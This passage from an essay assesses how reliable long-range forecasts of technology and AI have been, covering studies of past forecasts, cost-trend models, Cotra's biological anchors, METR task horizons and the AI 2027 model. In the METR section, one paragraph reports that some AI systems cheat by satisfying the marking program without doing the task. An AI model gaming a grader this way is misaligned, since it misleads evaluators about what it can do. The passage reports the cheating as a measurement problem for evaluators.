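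This result is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but several choices made it more favorable. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to grade. They also gave credit for easy ones, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", and for the use of drones as scouts, which armies had already tried by 1991. The list also contains opposite forecasts on a few subjects. One forecast was for an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another was for no such guns on land or in the air, so a failure for one could be a success for the other. Other choices made the test harder. Kott and Perconti turned cautious statements ("if research succeeds, this may be available") into flat predictions, and they published two years before the deadline, when some of the forecasts they graded as failures could still have come true.

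They also report a score of 89% when a forecast counts as right if its field has advanced and still attracts research money. That standard is much too loose, because a 1967 prediction that fusion power stations would be running by 2000 would meet it.

As they acknowledge, their most serious gap is that they did not count the technologies nobody predicted. This matters because an army could correctly foresee 60 weapons and still have forecast poorly if it missed the one that defeated it.

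Kott and Perconti also cite a smaller study, by Parente and Anderson-Parente, of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur within thirty years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
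|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | An average grade of 2 or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies of many kinds | 11 or more | The event came within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care | 30 | A correct yes or no | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |

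The scores in the last column measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. A forecast is more likely to be scored as correct if it predicts that a prototype will exist by a distant deadline than if it names the year a technology will arrive.

The studies agree more on which subjects are predictable. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for sensors, networks and other information technology, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

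### Why the evidence is thin

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from studies of past forecasts how far Open Philanthropy should trust its own long-range forecasts, but he concluded that he could learn very little from the studies.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One, made in 1964, was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might count, or a program that scores well on IQ tests but can do nothing else. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. Its arrival could be dated to any of several decades, depending on how many people must have access for it to count as wide. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 depends on where city boundaries are drawn, and nobody seems to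 have published a count for exactly that year.

Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Being right half the time is fine for someone who claimed 50% confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90%. Most old forecasts lack a baseline, as Kurzweil's do. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, because even in the most famous exercises the organisers apparently never checked later whether the forecasts were right.

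Because of these gaps, reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on similar records. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had the consultancy Arb Research grade old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Heinlein did badly, but Karnofsky thought the record of futurists seemed "fine" overall. In the same year the programmer Dan Luu graded a different group of futurists, including Kurzweil, and found most of them wrong most of the time. He also thought Karnofsky's evidence had been graded too generously. Neither group is a random sample of forecasters, and the strictness of the grading alone can change a score a lot, as the two sets of grades for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions show.

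### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Some political forecasts are easier to score than most of these technology forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists for explicit probabilities on precise questions, some of which looked 25 years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts about two things that change slowly: which countries openly have nuclear weapons, and where national borders run.

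The accuracy score, called the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well forecasters distinguished cases where the event happened from cases where it didn't. For example, if you pick at random one country that acquired nuclear weapons and one that didn't, the AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave the first country the higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

Their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), gives accuracy scores by how far ahead the forecasts looked. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the specialists had no clear advantage, and accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Tetlock had earlier written that nobody could predict political events ten years ahead beyond the very obvious.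 These results don't fit that claim well, unless the nuclear questions count as obvious.

The 1997 forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons only partly tested long-range accuracy. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, though it did not openly declare itself a nuclear power until 1998. Pakistan followed within weeks, and North Korea, the third and last country to go nuclear in the forecast period, tested a bomb in 2006. All three therefore went nuclear within nine years of the forecasts, and the remaining sixteen years tested only whether people had expected too many others to do so. AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance on average, and it did not go nuclear.

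Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study, including small samples and rushed forecasters, and hope mainly to encourage better studies. The commentator Daniel Treisman offers a plausible explanation for the difference between the two subjects. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists can check for them, whereas borders move for many local reasons. If that's right, a forecast's accuracy depends less on how far ahead it looks than on whether anyone knows the conditions for the event, and nobody knows those conditions for superhuman intelligence.

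### How the error in a cost forecast grows

Researchers have a formula for how the accuracy of technology cost forecasts falls as they reach further ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of products from transistors and solar panels to beer. They built on work by Bela Nagy and colleagues, who had compared several rules for predicting costs on much the same data. Two rules did best, and about equally well. One is that cost falls exponentially with time, as in Moore's law, and the other, Wright's law, is that it falls with the total number of units ever made. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, later worked out the range of error for forecasts using Wright's law. While production grows exponentially, the two rules give the same curve, so a forecaster may learn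 which one matters only when production slows.

Farmer and Lafond treat progress as a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the logarithm of the cost. Each year

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise,

where the drift μ is the average yearly change and *K* is the typical size of the noise. A bad year is not made up later, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the past *m* years, multiply it by τ, and add it to today's value.

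Two things then go wrong. New noise piles up, which contributes a variance of K²τ. And the forecaster has only estimated the drift, with a variance of K²/m, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast, contributing K²τ²/m. Together,

variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m).

With 20 past observations, the typical forecast error is 2.5 times the yearly noise at five years, since √(5 + 25/20) = 2.5, and 8.7 times at thirty. The first term under the root comes from random yearly changes and the second from not knowing the true trend, which becomes the larger source of error once the forecast horizon is longer than the record.

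The full formula in the paper has an extra factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate the noise from the same data. Even that proved too hopeful. Good years tend to follow good years and bad ones follow bad ones, which roughly doubles the squared error. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for this, the figures for 20 observations are:

| Years ahead | Simple formula | Noise estimated from the data | Corrected for runs of good and bad years |
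|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 12.4 |

They tested the model by making forecasts from past dates, each based on the previous six years of prices, and comparing them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. Once they had set the strength of the runs to match the data, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies. Beyond eleven years, there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this well.

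For solar panels, whose price fell by about 10% a year with noise of 0.15, an error of 12.4 times the yearly noise means that the predicted price after thirty years is off by a factor of 6.5, or nearly nineteen years of progress. For transistors the noise is larger, 0.24, and the factor is about 20, but their price fell so fast that this is only six years of progress. Someone predicting when transistors will reach a certain price can therefore get the date roughly right even if they are badly wrong about the price at any given time.

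By the same arithmetic, a typical forecast error for transistors after about two decades would be a factor of nine. As a rough comparison, Kurzweil's formula for computing power was off by a factor of about twenty, which is worse than typical but not extremely unusual.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The forecast errors they measured are therefore those of someone who has already picked a technology that will keep improving. Experts have done worse than that, since Farmer and Lafond report that for decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

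Solar power also shows that a forecast's accuracy depends on which quantity is extrapolated. Farmer and Lafond expected panels to keep getting cheaper by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, and prices have since fallen faster than they expected. They also mentioned that a simple extrapolation of solar energy's growth would give it 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use. A price can keep falling for a long time, but a share of the market has a ceiling and depends on power grids, storage and what people already own.

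### From prices to new abilities

These results support one step of Kurzweil's argument, his extrapolation of the price of computing. That price is a continuing trend with a long record, in the field where forecasters have done best. Errors in such forecasts grow steadily, so the forecasts remain useful for more than a few years. A critic who says that nobody can extrapolate technology decades ahead is wrong about costs. Still, most of the evidence covers forecasts of up to twenty years, and Kurzweil was forecasting forty years ahead, to 2045.

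Cost data cannot test the next step, from cheap computing to superhuman intelligence. The random walk requires a measurement for every year, and there are none for an ability that nobody has built yet. The cost of DNA sequencing, one of the 53 technologies, fell by more than half each year on average, but extending that trend gives only the price of reading a genome. Medicine has to advance separately, as with Nordmann's lab on a chip.

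The lists that Albright and the Army scientists graded do include new abilities, so they are closer to what a Singularitarian forecasts. They are more relevant to Kurzweil's date for human-level machines than to his date for the Singularity. Kott and Perconti's rule can settle a claim like "A machine will pass this test by 2029", since one working system is enough. But the Singularity requires human life to change, and Kott and Perconti avoided questions about adoption because it depends on much besides the technology. Kay's example is automated shops, which Kahn and Wiener's generation expected. They became feasible, but people didn't want them.

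Even for machines, past forecasts don't give a clear accuracy rate. The successful forecasts that Albright's judges rated highest were mostly for wider uses of things that already existed in 1967, such as lasers, satellites and computers. The forecast of human hibernation, which would have been a new ability, failed. Superhuman intelligence would run on computers, a field where about 80% of forecasts came true, but it would also be a new ability, as hibernation would have been. None of these studies gives a separate score for new abilities in computing. The closest forecasts are the 95 dates for human-level AI, which mostly show that people tend to predict it is twenty years away.

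## Have newer ways of forecasting AI met the criticism?

Since 2020, several forecasters have published calculations of when AI will reach some level of ability, stating their assumptions and often including code that anyone can rerun. These forecasts address some of the complaints about Kurzweil because they give probabilities instead of a single year, and some of their predictions can be checked within months. But they still depend on a growth curve and a premise linking that curve to the predicted ability.

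### Cotra's biological anchors

Kurzweil estimated when computers would be powerful enough to do what a brain does. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when somebody could afford to train such a machine, which takes far more computation than running it for a moment. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) presented her estimate as work in progress and warned that many of the inputs were not "pinned down well".

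Her subject was transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the calculation in a summary of her report. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
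3. Estimate how quickly computing will get cheaper and how much more developers will spend on it.
4. For each year, work out the chance that the largest affordable training run is big enough.

In the first and hardest step, Cotra took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to estimate the computation that went into "training" it. She settled on six, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

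| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | A brain-sized network that learns from lessons of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | Lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
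| Neural network, long | Lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% allows for the possibility that all six are much too low.

The neural-network anchors assume a machine that does about as much processing per second of experience as a brain. The computation needed to train it is then

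processing per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons,

where a lesson is the stretch of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that completes sentences can learn from a few words at a time, but one that runs a company might have to wait months to find out whether it chose well. Cotra considered the length of a lesson her largest source of uncertainty.

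For the later steps, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these rates would multiply the effective computation in the largest run (computation adjusted for better algorithms) by about 2.5 each year.

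The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, whose organisation had asked for the report, called the method the best then available for estimating a date, but conceded that it didn't have much history.

A reader who disagrees with one of Cotra's numbers can change it and see how the date changes, which nobody can do with Kurzweil's step from cheap computing to 2045. Her linking premise is also explicit, but it may be false. Lin, in *Biological anchors external review*, gives reasons to doubt that the kinds of model in use in 2022 could become AGI with any amount of computation, and if Lin is right, none of the anchors gives a date.

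### Twenty watts

The best-known objection came from Yudkowsky (2021), who thought the whole approach was a mistake. He wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a dialogue with earlier forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec predicted that strong AI would arrive around 2010, because supercomputers would by then match the brain's 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI.

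Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first but almost no information about the other two, and not knowing either one was enough to ruin his forecast.

Yudkowsky then compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and thinks that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how a brain computes. The analogy is a little unfair, since two machines that do the same calculations are closer to doing the same job than two that draw the same power. But Cotra still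 has to show that the brain's computation is relevant, and her six anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, which suggests that she couldn't show it very precisely.

Yudkowsky's next point is stronger. Cotra treated her estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low. Yudkowsky argued that as knowledge accumulates, the least computation known to be enough to build a mind can be expected to fall, so an estimate based on today's methods will tend to be too high. Cotra had included better algorithms for this reason, but he replied that researchers would find a different route rather than follow hers more efficiently.

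He also mocked Cotra's median date, which was thirty years away, just as Charles Platt had said forecasts of strong AI always are. Past forecasts don't quite fit that pattern. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in 1999 Moravec moved his date to 2040, so his two forecasts were for 22 and 41 years ahead. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s.

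### Which input was wrong?

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He thinks a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and Cotra had already moved hers to 2040 by 2022. But he found that she was nearly right about spending and the price of computing. Her large mistake was about algorithms. She expected them to become 30% more efficient a year, but the actual figure was around 200%.

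Cotra had based this input mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at something nobody has built. Alexander explains that the study had measured an easy task, where most of the possible improvement had already happened, and that progress on hard tasks is much faster. The study's figure was therefore already far too low, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further. She had admitted that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

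Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, made a similar check of a model that Davidson published in 2023. Davidson had kept much of Cotra's approach and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox reports that effective computation grew about twelvefold a year, against the 2.5-fold growth in the original. (Alexander puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold and the expected growth at 3.6-fold.)

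A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the largest training run of 2025 performed 10²⁶ operations, and ignore the limits on price and spending. The run would then reach each of Cotra's medians in these years:

| Anchor | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 12 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2030 | 2027 |
| Neural network, short | 2040 | 2031 |
| Genome | 2043 | 2031 |
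| Neural network, medium | 2046 | 2033 |
| Neural network, long | 2053 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2063 | 2039 |

Changing the anchor moves the date by 33 years at the slower growth rate, but by only 12 at the faster one. The growth rate caused most of the error, although the anchors attracted most of the ridicule. The right-hand column is not a good forecast either, because growth that fast is hard to sustain. Crox expects that after about 2030 developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models.

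Crox's update moved Davidson's date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to about 2030. The new growth figures alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from an estimate that AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox admits that this estimate is hard to ground in evidence, so the update relies partly on the same kind of guess that undermined the original forecast.

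Commentators disagree about whether this vindicates Cotra's method or Yudkowsky's objection. Alexander says that correcting one input would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. He adds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects this defence. Its example is an economist whose forecast of next year's growth includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens sharing their technology. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would stop trusting the economist's other numbers.

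The same essay explains when rough estimates do work. Someone estimating the number of car dealerships in America can multiply five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, and typically end up wrong by a factor of less than five, because some errors offset others. This works only if every guess is roughly right. Averaging several answers helps when they are noisy measurements of the same thing, but not when none of them has any connection to it.

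The evidence is mixed on whether AI has advanced by a new route, as Yudkowsky predicted. From 2024 developers improved their models partly by letting them reason for longer before answering. Alexander regards this as a kink in a smooth trend. According to the reply to him, it is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since GPT-5 was a big improvement on GPT-4 with at most about ten times the training computation, whereas earlier generations had needed a hundred times as much. Both descriptions fit, because Yudkowsky never said how different a new method must be to count.

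He was right that Cotra's date was probably too late, and he gave a reason in advance, but he offered no calculation of how much too late. Cotra's mistake is easier to learn from. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, noticed in 2022 that her model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices when it should have used ranges. Her probabilities therefore seemed to cover all the uncertainty but left out the most important part.

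### How long a task can an AI finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is closer to ability than computing power is. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a 12-hour horizon may need much less than 12 hours to do a task that takes a person 12 hours.

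To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In one form it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With *b* at 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for all models since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A full working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double 7.4 times to reach it (log₂(2,000/12)). That takes 1.8 years at the faster rate and 4 years at the slower one.

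| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (a month and a half of work) | 4.4 | 1.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 7.4 | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 10.7 | 2.6 years | 5.7 years |

An error in the starting figure matters much less than an error in the rate. If the true horizon in February was 6 hours, the forecast dates move later by one doubling time.

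But a forecaster has to choose which rate to extend. The recent one is based on fewer models, and trends over short periods can be badly misleading. Sarma and colleagues mention METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released ten weeks before Opus 4.6. Those two models alone would imply that the horizon doubles every two months. METR suggested that the speed-up since 2024 might be a one-off gain from training models to carry out long tasks.

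In principle, the method meets the demand for early tests well. In August 2026, the horizon would be about 49 hours at the faster rate and about 23 at the slower one. But METR cannot tell these apart yet. It warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its present tasks are that long.

Suppose a system completes five of ten 16-hour tasks. The usual 95% range for its true success rate is about 24% to 76%. If these tasks were the only evidence, the formula above, with *b* at 1, would give a horizon anywhere from 5 to 51 hours. METR gets a narrower range by also using shorter tasks, but then it has to assume that the curve keeps its shape for longer ones.

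A further problem is that some systems cheat by satisfying the program that marks the task without doing the work. Suppose a system solves four of the ten tasks honestly, passes two by cheating and fails four. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is about 11 hours. If it counts the cheating as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is 24 hours. If it leaves those two tasks out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours. METR ordinarily counts detected cheating as failure, which is sensible, but a system that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly.

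Forecasts based on task horizons still need the linking premise, but it is a smaller assumption than before, because a task horizon is a better guide to what a machine can do than the price of a calculation. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to mark the result, and much real research has neither. METR's human workers are also not a fixed standard, as titotal (2025) points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. They were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. The machines would have shorter horizons if they were compared with experts doing familiar work.

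Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to automate research, either. Alexander doubts it has to be years, because an AI company could get useful work from successive employees who each stay for less than a year. Whether this works depends on how much each employee can hand over to the next.

### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Alexander wrote much of the text. None of its authors had 2027 as their median date, but they considered it plausible and supported it with a model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which titotal describes as an AI that can do an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast as a person and at a thirtieth of the cost.

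One of its two methods extends METR's trend, using the stricter 80% horizon:

1. Start in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in four and a half months.
2. Choose the horizon that would make an AI a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland ten years.
3. Extend the trend to that point, either with a constant doubling time or on a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave each option a probability of roughly 40%.
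4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap, then shorten the whole period because AI will be speeding up the research.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range of dates.

titotal, a computational physicist, objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on, and an endless series of them adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. So the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. With *t* in months, the formula is

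horizon = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.6.

This is the same kind of curve that von Foerster and his students fitted to world population, with an exponent of 6.6 where they had 0.99. The date of infinity comes from the doubling time and the 10%, and has nothing to do with how capable AI is at the start. One reader tested this by starting the model at 15 nanoseconds, with results like those in the last row here:

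| Start | Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | A month and a half | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten years | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, AI that could barely do anything would still become a superhuman coder in under four years.

A machine that could finish a project of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the idea is less absurd than an infinite population. But the date when the model reaches an infinite horizon depends on an assumption with little evidence behind it, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave the first doubling time a range but treated the 10% as certain. An AI that starts at 15 minutes would reach a ten-year horizon in 37 months at 10%, 51 months at 5% and 28 months at 15%.

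Lifland and Jurkovic offered several reasons to expect acceleration. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against acceleration, because a chart of release dates makes progress look faster than it was if old models waited longer for release than new ones. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another was that once an AI can do month-long tasks, two-month tasks should need few extra skills. The curve implies that this step takes about 60% as long as the step from one day to two. titotal doubts this, because an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's project needs experience that few tutorials provide.

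The forecasters accepted some of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, but they still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. They replied that a model restricted to well-measured trends would leave out things that clearly matter, such as AI's contribution to research, and that theirs was the least bad model available. They also argued that moving from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks must be easier than moving from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. That argument sounds right, but it concerns tasks far longer than any in the data, and in many of its runs the model applied the acceleration from the first doubling onward.

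Others were divided over titotal's critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* says its writer had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code.

A close match with the past would not have proved the curve right, as the population curve showed, but the forecasters needed some evidence for choosing it. Their forecast has the same fault as Kurzweil's double exponential. This time, though, the model's code was public, so a critic working in his spare time could find the fault within three months. Lifland released a revised version that put a range on the 10% and had medians of 2029 and 2030.

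The story made dated predictions, and Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo graded those for 2025 in early 2026. They judged that most of the events were on schedule but that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the story's pace. In the story, the superhuman coder appears in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until about March 2028. Like Kurzweil, they graded their own predictions, but they did so within a year and reported that they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

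### Forecasts that have resolved

Some forecasts of AI have been very accurate. In 1995, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that one would overtake Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). The forecast needed almost no linking premise because chess ratings measure the ability being forecast and Kasparov's rating was the target, but no such scale exists for general intelligence.

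Forecasters have done worse on newer tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it solved 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute had put similar questions to the participants in its 2022 tournament, and in 2025 it compared their answers with what had happened. AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. The other questions concerned scores on three benchmarks:

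| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse. The four results are not independent, because the same improvement in language models drove all of them. They still count against the common view that AI forecasters are always too optimistic. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

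A forecaster who underestimates benchmark scores has not necessarily predicted AGI too late. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years and that test questions leak into training data. A system's scores can therefore rise faster than its usefulness. They call the whole field of AGI forecasting immature, mainly because so few of its forecasts have resolved, and recommend that people independent of the AI companies test the influential forecasting models against events.

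Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing have all moved towards earlier dates. But all three moved in response to the same AI systems, as the successive surveys did. They also observe that colleagues with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions about AGI.

Better scoring of short-range forecasts may not end those disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no clear relationship between how accurately people forecast the next few years and how worried they were about extinction by 2100.

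## Can a flawed method reach a right conclusion?

Kurzweil expected programmers to get their software by copying the brain, Cotra badly underestimated progress in algorithms, and the model behind *AI 2027* could reach an infinite task horizon from almost any starting point. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so machines may still match people around the dates these forecasters gave. A critic who refutes the argument has to say separately what we should believe about the conclusion.

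### What a refuted argument leaves behind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level machines by a certain date. She reads an argument that would raise her estimate to 60% if it were sound, and then a critic convinces her that it isn't. She should go back to 10%. Dropping to zero would treat a bad argument for the forecast as evidence against it. If she is only 80% sure that the critic is right, her estimate should be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

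The criticism also undermines her 10% figure if she picked it up from articles that repeated the same argument.

Refuting an argument weakens its conclusion more when no other argument supports it. Without Kurzweil's billionfold threshold, there is no reason to favor 2045 over 2044 or 2060, and each of the next hundred years might deserve a probability of about 1%. The broader claim that machines will match people sometime this century keeps whatever other support it has.

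A long search that turns up only bad arguments can also count against a claim. Suppose supporters would have an 80% chance of finding a good argument by now if the claim were true, and only a 20% chance of finding one that looked good if it were false. If they have found nothing, a claim that started with a 10% probability (odds of 1:9) falls to about 3% (1:36). This reasoning is fair against perpetual motion, since anyone with a working machine could show it. It is weaker against a forecast, because an event can be coming even if nobody has a good argument for its date.

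Correcting a forecast's method sometimes changes only the predicted date. Correcting Kurzweil's formula for computing power delays the hardware he predicts by about six years. That is a problem for a forecast of 2029, but it gives little reason to think the predicted event will never happen.

### Wegener's continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum the Atlantic, are found on both sides. Glaciers had left traces of about the same age in India, Australia, Africa and South America.

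Wegener was right that the continents move, but wrong about how and how fast. He suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed them, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also pictured continents ploughing through the ocean floor, whereas they move as parts of plates that also include ocean floor. He concluded from measurements of longitude that Greenland was moving away from Europe at over thirty metres a year, when the true rate is about two centimetres.

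In 1930, Wegener's critics had good grounds for rejecting the forces he proposed and his rates of drift. But many of them concluded that the continents had not moved, which didn't follow. The matching fossils on separate continents still needed an explanation, and the usual one was that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk. Wegener had pointed out that continental rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor. Geologists also didn't always insist on a mechanism, since they had accepted the ice ages long before they agreed on what caused them.

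A critic who gave continental drift a 20% chance in 1930 would have been reasoning well, even though continents do move. Most of the evidence that settled the question came in the 1950s and 1960s, from the magnetism of rocks on land and from matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, where new sea floor forms.

Many theories without a mechanism turn out to be false, though people with unpopular theories like to compare themselves to Wegener. The Australian geologist S. Warren Carey, for example, used the same matching coastlines to argue that the Earth's expansion had separated the continents. Like Wegener, he had no convincing cause for the process he proposed, and later measurements contradicted his theory.

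Wegener's best evidence did not depend on his mechanism, so it survived when the mechanism failed. Kurzweil had little such independent evidence in 2005, when his 2029 date rested mostly on the hardware trend and the plan to copy the brain. More exists now, because companies have built machines whose abilities other people can measure. Those measurements support or undermine his date whatever we think of his book.

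### Moravec's dates

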